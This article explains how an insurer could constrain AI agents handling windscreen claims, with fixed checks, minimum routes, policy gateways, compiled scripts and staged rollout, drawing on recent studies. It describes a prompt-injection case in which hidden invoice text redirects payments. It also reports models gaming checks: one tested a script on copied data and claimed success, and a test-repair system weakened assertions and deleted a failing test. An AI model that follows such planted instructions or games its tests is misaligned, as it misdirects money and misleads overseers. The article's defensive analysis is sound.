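Fixed checks can replace 500 approvals a day only if the agent can't bypass them. The agent therefore shouldn't hold the password to the payment system. It should send each proposed action to ordinary code, which carries out the action, changes it, blocks it or passes the case to a person.

Suppose the insurer lets an agent handle whole claims, including the large ones. The design could have these parts.

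| Part | In the windscreen process |
|---|---|
| Validated inputs | Code confirms that the subtotal and tax add up to the total and that the policy number exists |
| Closed list of actions | The agent can propose paying, referring to a handler or referring to a fraud investigator, and nothing else |
| Fixed order of steps | The payment tool stays locked until the log holds a cover look-up for the same policy |
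| Limits on amounts and permissions | The agent can read policies but not edit them, and can pay only garages on the insurer's list |
| Required minimum | Any claim over $1,000 goes at least as far as a handler |
| Scripted fallback | If the agent's output isn't on the list of actions, a script chooses the route |
| Human approval | A large payment waits until a handler has approved that claim, policy, amount and account |

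The agent still decides how to look for a missing policy and whether a small claim is unusual enough to send to a handler, but it shouldn't decide how much to pay. If the payment tool accepted any amount, the agent could split a $1,400 invoice into two payments of $700, and each would pass the $1,000 limit. The tool should accept only a claim number and look up the validated total itself.

### A minimum that the agent can't go below

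Of these parts, the required minimum has the clearest published test. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, rank the possible routes for a case from least to most cautious and apply one rule:

- if the agent's output is valid, the route carried out is the stricter of the agent's proposal and the required minimum
- if the output is invalid, the route carried out is the one the fallback script chooses

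Ordinary code calculates the minimum from validated data and doesn't pass the minimum to the model. When several rules apply to one case, the strictest sets the minimum. An output is invalid if the code can't parse it, if the route isn't on the list, or if the confidence score or the reason is missing.

For a $1,400 claim, the insurer's minimum is a handler. The rule gives these results.

| Agent's output | Route carried out |
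|---|---|
| Pay | Handler |
| Refer to a handler | Handler |
| Refer to a fraud investigator | Fraud investigator |
| "Pay $1,000 now and query the rest" | Handler, chosen by the fallback script |

No output from the agent can get this claim paid without a handler. A valid proposal can't make the route less strict than the minimum, because the system takes the stricter of the two. If the output is invalid, the system uses the script, which applies the same limit. This only works if the script and the minimum read the limit from the same place. If someone lowers the limit to $800 in the minimum but forgets the script, an invalid output on a $900 claim would get it paid without a handler.

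Developers should rank routes by how much human attention each brings to a claim, not by how much money it saves. Refusing a claim costs the insurer nothing, so a careless developer might rank refusal as the most cautious route, and the agent could then refuse any claim unchecked. A proposed refusal should go to a handler.

Pacella and colleagues tested the rule on the onboarding of new staff at a contact-centre company. The company built 166 invented but realistic profiles from 50 help-desk tickets. Before each new hire got access to company systems, a model chose standard handling, enhanced handling or human approval. Company policy required approval for anyone with high data access who was also a manager or a contractor. This applied to 43 profiles, all for supervisors or team leaders.

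| Model | Sensitive cases sent for approval | Other cases sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, no minimum | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Qwen 2.5, with minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Llama 3.1, no minimum | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| Llama 3.1, with minimum | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |

Without the minimum, Qwen chose enhanced handling for all 43 sensitive cases, one level below what the policy required. It still answered the approval question correctly 74% of the time, because most people needed no approval.

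The perfect score with the minimum follows from the rule itself, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. Only the results without the minimum were uncertain in advance, and they show less than they seem to because nobody had told the models when approval was compulsory. The windscreen agent has the $1,000 limit in its instructions and would surely do better than 0 of 43. Both models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters. The test does show that a model's judgment can look sensible yet differ from the firm's rule on every case that matters, and that a good average can hide this.

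In one logged run with the minimum in place, the code raised Qwen's choice in 143 of the 166 cases (86%), 43 times to human approval and 100 times from standard to enhanced. At that rate, the code determines most of the outcomes and the model mostly adds delay. The insurer should track the override rate, since a sudden rise may also be the first sign that the provider has changed the model.

Llama made the opposite error, referring cases needlessly, and the minimum can't correct this because it can only raise a route. The check therefore can't have caused the fall from ten needless referrals to eight. Pacella and colleagues ran the guarded version of Llama only once, so the fall is probably ordinary variation between runs. If the windscreen agent referred the same share (eight in 123, or 6.5%) of the 9,800 claims under $1,000, handlers would get about 640 extra claims a month, or 53 hours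 of work at five minutes each.

Pacella and colleagues suggest adding upper limits as well as lower ones. The insurer could have code pay any small claim with an exact policy match, active cover and a known garage. That would end most needless referrals, but the agent's proposals would no longer affect those claims.

### Whether a script would do the same job

Pacella and colleagues ran a script as a baseline, and it sent all 43 sensitive cases for approval and no others. They concede that a deterministic rule is enough for this decision on its own. They defend using an agent because firms are handing such decisions to agents anyway, and because the model can still choose wherever policy doesn't fix the answer.

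Their own data give little evidence that that freedom is valuable. Qwen also chose a role profile for each new hire, and nothing checked its choice. It agreed with the script in only about half the cases, and in 21% of cases its answer varied across three runs. The script's choice may not be the only good one, but a firm would want to know why the model's choice differed before trusting it.

A better reply is that firms want agents for the inputs a script can't read, such as emails and scanned invoices, while the study used only cases with clean, validated fields. Pacella and colleagues list errors in extracting data from documents among the risks their guarantee doesn't cover. The study therefore tested the minimum on cases where a firm has the least need for an agent.

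If the model misreads the total on the $1,400 claim as $140, the code calculates a minimum of "pay", the agent proposes "pay", and the wrong payment goes through even though the rule worked as designed. A minimum on the decision is therefore no substitute for checking the model's reading.

### Fixing the order of steps

Another way to limit an agent is to fix the sequence of its steps and offer it one tool at each step. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two invented tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. Both tasks always had the same four steps. Code checked each step's output and stopped the run if the output still failed after a limited number of retries.

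Dhage ran each version 100 times per task on two open models and measured the share of runs whose full record, including the agent's plan, tool calls and output, matched the most common record.

| Task | Model | Agent alone | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and validated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
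| Contract clauses | Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixed steps alone made reproducibility worse in two of the four settings and better in one, with no statistically significant difference in the fourth. Before starting work, the model wrote a plan in its own words, so the same step might appear as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. In successful runs, the tool calls and outputs were nearly identical even without the fixed steps. The drop in reproducibility from 56% to 38% therefore came from how the model worded its plans, not from what the agent did.

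Dhage then required the plan in a set format that listed each step and its tool. Code checked the plan against the permitted sequence and blocked every tool call until the two matched. Reproducibility rose to between 98% and 100%. The abstract reports 100% in all four settings, but the results table shows 98% in one of them, where the model twice failed to call a tool.

This is weaker evidence for validated plans than it appears from the numbers. Once a plan passed, the software logged a standard version instead of the model's own words, which removed differences in wording from the record. Each step also allowed only one tool, so all valid plans were the same. In the loan runs that Dhage reports for Qwen, the agent alone already got at least 97% right, so it had little room to improve.

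With the full set of constraints, the agent used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than it did alone in every setting, but the effect on running time depended on the model. Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster, while Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan. An insurer should time its own model before promising a faster process.

Routine windscreen claims follow the same steps every time, so a compiled workflow would be simpler than an agent that is allowed only one plan. In the exception queue, the search depends on what the invoice contains, so the insurer can let the agent choose the order of steps and enforce only the essential checks, such as a cover look-up before any payment.

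### Asking a second model to approve each action

Some rules seem too subtle to write as code, so a firm might have another model judge each action before the agent takes it. Khatchadourian compared this with simpler checks in a simulated bank's customer service department, where the agent used the bank's policy documents to answer customers and change their accounts.

There were three versions of the checks. The first had only structural checks in code, which confirmed that a proposed call had usable arguments, a label for whether it changed data, and an associated policy. The other two added a model that could block any change to an account. One used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the same model that ran the agent, and the other used Jev, a commercial service that picks an answer from a fixed set. The run ended after a third denial.

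Khatchadourian scheduled 1,080 runs, of which 810 formed the main comparison, with 90 tasks tried three times in each version.

| Version | Tasks completed | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 of 270 | 10 |
| With DeepSeek as judge | 81 of 270 | 7 |
| With Jev as judge | 70 of 270 | 7 |

The ranking would be the same whatever the results of the unknown runs. The structural checks also came first in both smaller comparisons, one with a different agent model and one in which the agent had to search for the policy documents itself.

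Much of the judges' poor performance came from a size limit. If the material for a decision exceeded 90,000 bytes, the software withheld the action without asking the judge. That happened to 28% of the proposed changes in the DeepSeek version and 26% in the Jev version. In 67 of the 71 DeepSeek runs that ended on a third denial, the judge itself had never denied an action. A larger limit might have closed some of the gap, but nobody can tell from these logs how much.

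Task completion also doesn't measure safety. Some of the actions may have been rightly withheld, but the study had no independent labels to show which, so the result doesn't prove that structural checks are safer. It does show that adding a judge can reduce completed work by a third, and a firm should find out how much safety the judge adds in return.

In a separate test, Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations with a known right answer, such as a referral offer before its expiry date, after it, or with today's date missing. The judge saw each situation three times and had to allow the request, block it or ask for review. DeepSeek gave the right answer in 83% of its usable replies and Jev in 55%. Jev was more consistent, but it gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine for DeepSeek. Jev approved a third of the requests where the evidence was missing and blocked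 37% of those it should have allowed.

The right answers in that test came from a program that applied the bank's rules. If a program can compare today's date with an expiry date, the firm doesn't need a model to do it. Model judges are worth testing only on rules that code can't check, such as one that depends on whether a customer's email is a complaint.

### Rules in code at every tool call

Software that checks each tool call against written rules is now a standard product. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts every request from the agent to its tools and allows or denies it under rules that the firm keeps outside the agent's code. Microsoft's free Agent Governance Toolkit does a similar job and can also hold a call until a person approves it, as Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains. Either would let a compliance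 team adjust the $1,000 limit without changing the agent.

Rules can also depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The insurer could tie each large payment to its approval this way, so a handler's approval of $1,400 to one garage wouldn't cover a payment of $1,900 or a payment to a different account.

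In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured the effect of such checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark in Princeton's tracker. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the airline's rules. Without checks, 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, were silent.

Reddy and colleagues added four checks that read the database before each change and rejected forbidden ones with a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it got right on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they didn't repeat that test. Part of the gain may come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what it did wrong.

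In an audit of the individual checks, the one on cancellations blocked 161 requests and was right every time, while the one on baggage blocked 42 and was right twice. Code applies a bad rule every time, so the insurer should run each new check over a few months of past claims and have a handler review the ones it would have blocked.

Blocking a request doesn't make the agent find the right answer. On one task the agent kept repeating forbidden requests and failed all five attempts. The insurer should send a claim to a handler after two or three rejections. It should also decide what happens if a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the request through, which is reasonable in an experiment, but the insurer should hold payments.

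Writing the rules is the laborious part, and models can help. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the written policies of an airline and a shop into rules, which ordinary code then tested before use. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 airline drafts because they couldn't work as written. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the customer had logged in. The ban covered the two look-ups needed to log in, so no conversation could have started.

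With the surviving rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. A looser reading of the rule on customer confirmation would lower the starting figure to 36.8%. The rules relied on facts from tool results and the customer's messages, not on the agent's statements, so the agent couldn't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer had agreed.

### What the checks can't catch

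The most common error that fixed checks miss is a wrong value that looks valid. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong J. Smith, every check still passes because the policy exists, the cover is active, the total is under the limit and the garage is on the list. *ConfGuard* (2026) points out that the leading systems for checking tool calls judge a value by where it came from and which tool may receive it. For agents that maintain machinery, the paper adds a check that the value is physically plausible for the equipment.

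The insurer could check prices in a similar way. If a windscreen for that model of car usually costs about $1,300, a total of $140 should go to a handler. This would catch the misread invoice, but not $1,300 misread as $1,200, or the wrong J. Smith.

A check can also enforce the wrong rule. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example that Amazon published with its language for rules about sequences of tool calls. A firm caps transfers at $5,000 in total, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The two versions differ by one word, and both look right to a reader. Amazon's automated analysis for its simpler rules can't be used on rules of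 this kind.

Amazon's running totals cover only a single session, and the caller decides when a new one begins. An insurer should start each claim in a new session, but this resets every total to zero. A cap on the agent's total daily payments, which would normally come to about $320,000, therefore belongs in the payment system.

Finally, a document can contain instructions to the agent. A dishonest garage could add an instruction to its invoice, in tiny white type, to pay a different account. The checks limit what the model can do in response, though they don't stop it from reading or following the instruction. Yu and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on simulated banking tasks. They found that 46.5% succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded under a rule that money could go only to payees the customer had named or paid before.

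That rule lowered the agent's success on tasks without attacks from 79% to 71%, partly because the code refused to pay a genuine bill when the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still sent the planted payment to somebody the customer had paid before, which the rule allowed.

The windscreen process would have the same weak point. Hidden text couldn't get money sent to an unknown account, but it could lead the agent to charge the repair to another customer's policy that includes glass cover. The garage is on the list and the amount is under $1,000, so the code would pay. To make this harder, the insurer can have code compare the number plate on the invoice with the one on the policy and send the claim to a handler if they differ.

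## Using a model to write the script instead of running the process

Fixed checks limit what an agent can do, but the model still handles every claim. In a compiled workflow, the model writes a script, and its work ends once the script passes its tests.

### From written rules to released code

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for producing such scripts, aimed mainly at healthcare administration. Five of its nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, which sells this kind of automation. For windscreen claims, the stages would be as follows.

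1. Specification: the claims team writes down the inputs, the steps and the rules, including the $1,000 limit.
2. Generation: the model writes only the business rules, as functions of 20 to 50 lines. Templates that developers have already tested supply the rest, such as connecting to a database or retrying after a timeout.
3. Security test: scanning programs search the code for known weaknesses, such as passwords in the text or database queries that an outsider could rewrite.
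4. Syntax test: other programs check that the code is well formed and doesn't, for example, compare a date with a sum of money.
5. Execution test: the code runs on sample claims in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't pay anyone.
6. Accuracy test: a program compares the code's decisions on past claims with the right ones.
7. Release: a person reads and approves the code, and the insurer stores it with the specification and test results.

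In Trooskens and colleagues' pipeline, code that passes the four tests can go into service without the approval in step 7. The insurer needs that step because it would require the same approval for any other change to a payment script.

When a test fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which writes a new version. In the published pseudocode, the new version goes on to the next test without repeating the one it failed. If a version failed the accuracy test, which comes last, its replacement would therefore go into service untested. The working system may be stricter than its pseudocode, but the insurer should make sure every rewritten version starts again at the security test.

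### Calling a model only to read documents

Trooskens and colleagues also built a mixed form for documents such as photographed invoices. The code calls a model with a fixed instruction and accepts only an answer in a fixed format. This is the arrangement chosen earlier for the routine windscreen steps, except that here a model writes the code.

In the paper's example, a health insurer decides whether to cover a drug for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts four facts from the patient's notes: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar reading, the body mass index (BMI), and whether an earlier treatment failed. The code approves the drug for anyone with diabetes, and for anyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed. It refuses everyone else.

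The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the published code has none. It does send implausible blood sugar readings to a person, although blood sugar plays no part in the decision. If the model misread a BMI of 28.0 as 280, the code would approve the drug for a patient whose earlier treatment had failed. The example is only an illustration, but the mismatch shows why somebody has to compare generated code with its specification line by line.

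### What the Compiled AI study found

Trooskens and colleagues tested the approach with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. In the first test, the system had to turn each of 400 plain-English requests into a call to the right function with the right arguments. The model wrote correct code for 384 of them (96%). That code ran without a model in about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for asking the model directly.

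The accuracy test caught all 16 failures. Trooskens and colleagues report that the 384 successes ran with 100% reliability, but this is largely a result of the design, since only code that gave the known right answers reached that stage. They report no separate trial on new inputs.

Writing the code took 9,600 tokens per workflow, and a direct call to the model took 552 tokens per request. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is:

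9,600 / 552 ≈ 17

After 1,000 uses, the compiled version has used 57 times fewer tokens. These functions are tiny, though, and the calculation leaves out people's time. Suppose the insurer's staff spend 20 hours at $80 an hour writing the specification and checking the code. At the prices used earlier, an agent costs about 5 cents a claim, and a script that calls a model once to read the invoice costs about 1 cent. The insurer would recover the $1,600 in staff time after 40,000 claims, or four months' work.

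The second test used 5,680 invoices in many layouts, often badly scanned.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Compiled code that calls a model to read | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% |

The rules did worst on customer names and amounts of money, getting only about one in ten right. They had to handle layouts from hundreds of suppliers, so the comparison understates how well bots do when they read only a few familiar layouts. The more useful result is that putting the model inside fixed code did not reduce accuracy.

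It didn't fix the model's mistakes either, and one key field in five was wrong. If the windscreen process had that error rate on each of three fields (policy number, date and total), and the errors were independent, only 51% of claims would have all three right (0.8³). Windscreen invoices are probably easier, and newer models read documents better, but the insurer should measure this step's error rate on its own invoices before it relies on the code that follows.

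### Scripts for websites

In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026), of the automation company Selfotix, applied the idea to websites. A program first strips a web page of everything irrelevant, which shortens it by up to 85%. A model then reads the page once and writes a list of browser steps in a fixed format. A person reviews the list, and a small program carries it out.

| Task | Usable scripts | Correct results when run | Correct overall |
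|---|---|---|---|
| Extract business listings | 46 of 50 | 98% | 90% |
| Fill in forms | 8 of 10 | 95% | 76% |
| Identify a website's software | 47 of 50 | 96% | 90% |

The last column multiplies the first two results. Filling in forms, the task closest to claims work, had the lowest success rate and only ten attempts. Chundru argues that a person can correct a faulty script in seconds and bring reliability close to 100%, but reports no test of this. Chundru also estimates, from a formula rather than measured runs, that extracting 500 business profiles would cost $150 with an agent, $15 if the agent reused most of its earlier reading, and less than 10 cents with a compiled script.

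Two university studies give better evidence on cost. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), an agent did three everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, such as moving an alarm and disabling the others. A model then wrote a workflow for each task from recordings of the successful runs. The workflows succeeded on all 30 new cases and the agent on 29, and a typical workflow run cost 98 times less than an agent run. Including the cost of making the recordings and writing the workflow, each workflow paid for itself after 31 to 50 uses. All the new cases repeated requests from the recordings with different data.

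Screen-based work is harder to compile. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 20 attempts to turn agents' work on phone, desktop and web applications into programs, and only 11 produced a program that passed its tests. Those 11 recovered the cost of creating them after 2 to 16 uses, but that figure excludes the cost of the failed attempts. For one model, a typical failure used 6.6 times as many tokens as a typical success, because the system kept trying to repair the program. If that ratio held generally, and nine attempts in 20 failed, each working program would cost about six times as much as the successful attempts suggest. It could then take close to 100 uses to recover that cost. The insurer, with 10,000 claims a month, would reach that number in a morning, but a rare task might never reach it.

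### Valid structure and wrong meaning

A script can pass the security, syntax and execution tests and still do the wrong job. IBM measured how often this happens in a product where users describe an IT task in English and a model builds the workflow. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 29 real requests with two versions of the software, running each combination eight times for a total of 2,784 runs.

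The older version asked the model for the whole workflow at once. Depending on the model, 31.5% to 82.8% of runs produced a structurally valid workflow. The newer version had the model list the variables first, then build the main steps, then fill in the loops and branches. That raised the range to 74.1–97.8%.

Wrenn and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether structurally valid workflows did what the user had asked. The best model satisfied 16 of the 29 requests (55.2%). GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best structure score (97.8%), satisfied two (6.9%). With the newer software, it often produced a valid workflow that did nothing and contained only a comment saying the necessary actions were unavailable.

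None of the six is a leading model today, and no human experts checked the judge's verdicts, so the exact percentages matter little. An accuracy test is needed because a workflow can be structurally valid and still not do what was asked. IBM's software checked only structure before handing over a workflow, and Wrenn and colleagues conclude that people still need to review workflows before running them.

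### Cases that nobody wrote down

An accuracy test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a specification usually omits some. Suppose the claims team writes "remove duplicate invoices". One programmer would keep the first copy and pay it, while another would remove both copies and pay neither.

A human programmer might ask which reading the team meant, but Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* that models tended to pick one and write the code. They rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make them ambiguous, and on one set GPT-4's repeated answers conflicted 28% of the time, compared with 14% for the original, clear wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are probably better at this. The insurer could use such conflicts by having a model write the script five times from the same specification, running all five on last month's claims, and asking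 the claims team about every claim where the results differ.

Working from recordings instead of a written specification has the same weakness. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave the model one recording per task, the alarm workflow succeeded on 4 of 10 new cases and a workflow for deleting songs succeeded on 2 of 10. One recording can't show which details vary, so the model treated the recorded request as the general rule. With three recordings per task, both workflows succeeded on all 10 cases.

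Rare cases need many more recordings. A hundred recorded windscreen claims would probably include at most one customer who shares a name with another, and quite possibly none. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a sensible way to handle such gaps. Its workflow for requesting money passed 15 of 21 tests on cases left out of the recordings. The other six needed branches that the recordings had never shown, and the workflow escalated them instead of guessing. For another task, the system refused to write a workflow because the recordings didn't settle how to carry out an irreversible action.

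### Code that nobody reads

The person who approves the script has the last chance to catch such mistakes, and generated code can be tiring to read. Its complexity score, which counts the independent paths through the code, averaged 24 in Trooskens and colleagues' tests, compared with 8 for human-written code. The automatic security check caught only 15 of 20 samples that contained known weaknesses.

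A model that tests its own work may also test the wrong thing. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the model copied data from the recordings into its script, ran the script on that copy, and reported that the script worked. The insurer's staff should therefore choose the test claims and keep them away from the model.

A trial period can catch errors that a person misses when reading the script. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud network team turns agents' repeated solutions into code in two steps. An agent's solution first becomes a fixed procedure with a few calls to a model. Once that procedure has run successfully at least 50 times and a person has reviewed its logic, code can replace the remaining calls too. After eight months, code alone handled about 45% of runs, the mixed form 30% and agents 25%. Fifty successful runs can't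 rule out an error rate of just under 6%, however. The insurer handles about 50 claims an hour, so it can run a trial on several thousand.

### Screens that change and scripts that repair themselves

A compiled script that works through screens breaks when the screens change, just as the bot did. Chundru expects major redesigns only every year or so, but gives no data. Regenerating the script is cheap, but it produces new code. García-Carrasco and colleagues had the model write each workflow three times from the same recordings, and the three versions always differed in size or structure, though all nine passed. An insurer that regenerates a script therefore has to read and test all of it again.

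If the script stops with an error, the insurer can switch to a slower method. At Microsoft, a software update on network equipment changed the format of some output, and the code that read it failed. The system went back to using a model to read the output, then returned to code after a series of clean runs. Ming and colleagues note that silent failures are still an open problem. For example, if a redesign swaps two columns in the policy system, the script may read the wrong date and carry on.

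RPA vendors now offer models that repair broken scripts during a run. In an example from UiPath, a link changed from "Sign in with another account" to "Log in with another account", and the model wrote a new selector for it. That repair is harmless, but the same kind of repair could do harm on a payment screen, where the model might replace a missing "Pay" button with "Pay all".

Such a repair also means the script that ran is not the one somebody approved. Oracle's *Configure AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots* describes a repair that takes effect during the run and leaves the original configuration unchanged, so that developers can review the repair and include it in the next version. This works well for controlling later versions, but the insurer's change records would show the same script all month even though the robot had clicked a different button on some days. The log therefore needs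 to record every repair, with the old and new selectors and the claims it affected.

Firms can also limit what the repair model does. UiPath's *Governance* page lists one setting that lets the model recommend a repair and another that lets it apply the repair by itself. Other settings restrict it to certain applications or stop it from closing security pop-ups. The insurer could allow automatic repairs on the policy search, which doesn't change any records, and require a developer's approval for repairs on the payment screen.

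Letting a model change the rules or the tests is riskier than letting it find a moved button. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied 300 reports from a system that wrote and repaired tests for a large business application. The system got seven of ten groups of tests to pass, but in one of the seven it had replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value, and in another it had deleted the failing test. This is one author's study of one system, but the same risk exists wherever passing the tests is the model's only goal. A model told to make the windscreen script run again could remove the check that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. Lee recommends that a person approve any change that weakens or removes a check.

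### Which of the lost properties return

The compiled workflow restores what the firm had with a bot, but only for the steps that run as code. In the mixed form, the step that reads the invoice still depends on a model.

| Property | Steps that run as code | Reading the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Restored | Open, but the insurer can store what the model returned |
| Auditability | Restored if the insurer keeps every version and logs repairs | Mostly restored, because anyone can compare the stored fields with the invoice |
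| Failure predictability | Restored to the level of a bot | Open, so the insurer has to sample |

The process is reproducible again because the script always follows the same steps to the same decision when given the same fields. If the insurer stores the fields that the model returned for claim 4417, it can rerun the script on them a year later and get the same $640 payment, even if the model would by then read the invoice differently. An auditor can also go back to testing the $1,000 limit only once.

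The process can be audited again because its decision rules are in the script's code. For each claim, the model supplies only a few values that a person can check against the page, so it matters much less why it read a 3 as an 8. Instructions hidden in an invoice can still corrupt those values, but they can't add or reorder steps.

Failure predictability is the weakest of the three. A wrong rule in the code is as easy to find and trace as one in a bot's script, but the model can misread any invoice. A fixed format ensures only that the answer looks like a date, not that it is the right date. The script checks the total and the policy number but not the repair date. That date affects the decision only when a policy or its glass cover started or ended around the time of the repair, so the insurer should send those claims to a person and sample them more heavily when it measures the model's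 reading accuracy.

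## Moving a live process from script to agent

The insurer can test and release a compiled workflow like any other script. If it instead has an agent handle whole claims within fixed checks, it must replace a working bot while about 500 claims arrive every working day. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that assigns tasks to agents, recommends testing the new system on past cases, running it without letting it act, giving it low-risk work, and then comparing it with the old system on randomly assigned cases. Before starting these steps, the insurer has to know what the existing bot does.

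### Writing down what the bot does

Scripts often contain rules that appear in no manual. The American Accounting Association's *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, which summarises interviews with professionals, reports that firms often use RPA as a quick fix for problems in the underlying systems. The windscreen script might add a zero to policy numbers from an insurer that the firm once bought, because the policy system stores them that way. An agent following the official procedure would not find those policies.

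*AgentModernize* (2026) describes a way to recover such rules from old code. A model lists the explicit rules, found in conditions and comments, and the implicit ones, inferred from default values, error handling and links between programs. It gives each rule a confidence score. The insurer could use such a list as a first draft for a developer to check against the script.

Other rules are known only to staff. The handlers who clear the exception queue may know, for example, that one garage always sends a draft invoice before the real one. The claims manager should review the combined list and decide which rules belong in the agent's instruction, which belong in fixed checks, and which were mistakes.

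### Building the test set

The bot's past decisions can't serve as the right answers for testing the agent, because the agent would be marked wrong whenever it avoided one of the bot's errors. People have to label the claims instead. At Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million customers, three analysts labelled past support conversations and explained their choices, and the majority label was used (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*).

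The insurer needs a random sample of past claims, plus additional large claims, claims from customers who share a name, and at least one claim for each rule on the manager's list. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds past failures to the set, then freezes it so that later versions are tested on the same cases. Developers shouldn't use these claims while they write the agent's instructions.

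### Running both on live claims

The next stage is shadow mode. The agent receives each new claim and proposes a decision, but it has read-only access to the policy system, and its payment tool records the proposal without paying. The bot continues to process claims as before. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in IT departments, recommends starting this way.

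In shadow mode, the agent has to see each claim in the state the bot saw it. If it opens claim 4417 after the bot has paid, it will find the payment and may propose rejecting the claim as a duplicate. The fixed checks should run too, so that the insurer can compare the whole system with the bot and see what the checks blocked. The insurer can't use shadow mode to see how the agent reacts when a real payment times out, so it should test that on a copy of the payment system.

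A month of shadow mode would include the end-of-month rush. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout with more stages at the technology company T-Tech, where a new process can reach partial automation within two weeks. The company first recorded how staff worked. A model then suggested each step, and staff accepted or corrected it. After that, the software acted alone, but only on steps where a second model predicted that staff would agree. Of 9,370 suggestions that staff rejected over four days, an estimated 37% were rejected because of personal preference or optional steps. The windscreen insurer should therefore have someone judge each disagreement before counting it as an error.

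### Comparing 1,000 claims

Suppose the bot and the agent process the same 1,000 windscreen claims. The agent alone is right on 30, and the bot alone is right on 12. On the other 958, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims don't help show which system is more accurate. Reviewers only have to read the claims where the outcomes differ, because when the two systems reach the same outcome, they must both be right or both be wrong.

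The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's test:

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the systems were equally accurate, the 42 claims would split roughly evenly, and a result of 7.7 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The agent is therefore probably more accurate, by about 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.1).

The insurer still can't conclude that it should switch, because the test gives every error the same weight. The bot may have put all 30 of its failures in the exception queue, where a handler would settle them in two and a half hours. But if four of the agent's 12 errors were claims over $1,000 that it paid without referring them to a handler, it failed to refer one in five, since only about 20 of the 1,000 claims would be that large. At that rate, about 40 large payments a month would go out without approval. If they got past a fixed check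 in the payment tool, the check is flawed, perhaps because it relies on a total that the model misread.

Running the same test on large claims alone wouldn't help. All four disagreements went against the agent, but if the systems were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same system 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). The difference isn't statistically significant, yet no claims manager would accept the agent's four errors. The insurer should decide before the comparison that a single unreferred large claim fails the agent, whatever its total score. It should also run the agent on a whole month's large claims, about 200, because a random sample of a thousand claims contains only 20.

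The 30 claims that only the agent handled correctly may also have a common cause. If 20 of them came from one garage with a new invoice layout, a developer could add the layout to the script, and the agent would then trail 10 to 12 instead of leading 30 to 12. A fair comparison would use the repaired script. McNemar's test assumes that the claims are independent, and a script's errors often aren't.

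### Releasing the agent in stages

Nubank starts new versions of its agents on 1% to 5% of conversations. For the windscreen insurer, 1% would be 100 claims a month, and even a month without errors couldn't rule out an error rate of 3%. It could use these stages instead, each lasting a month:

| Agent's share | Claims a month | Claims reviewed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | All | 42 hours |
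| 25% | 2,500 | 500 at random | 42 hours |
| 95% | 9,500 | 300 at random, plus those that code flags | 25 hours or more |

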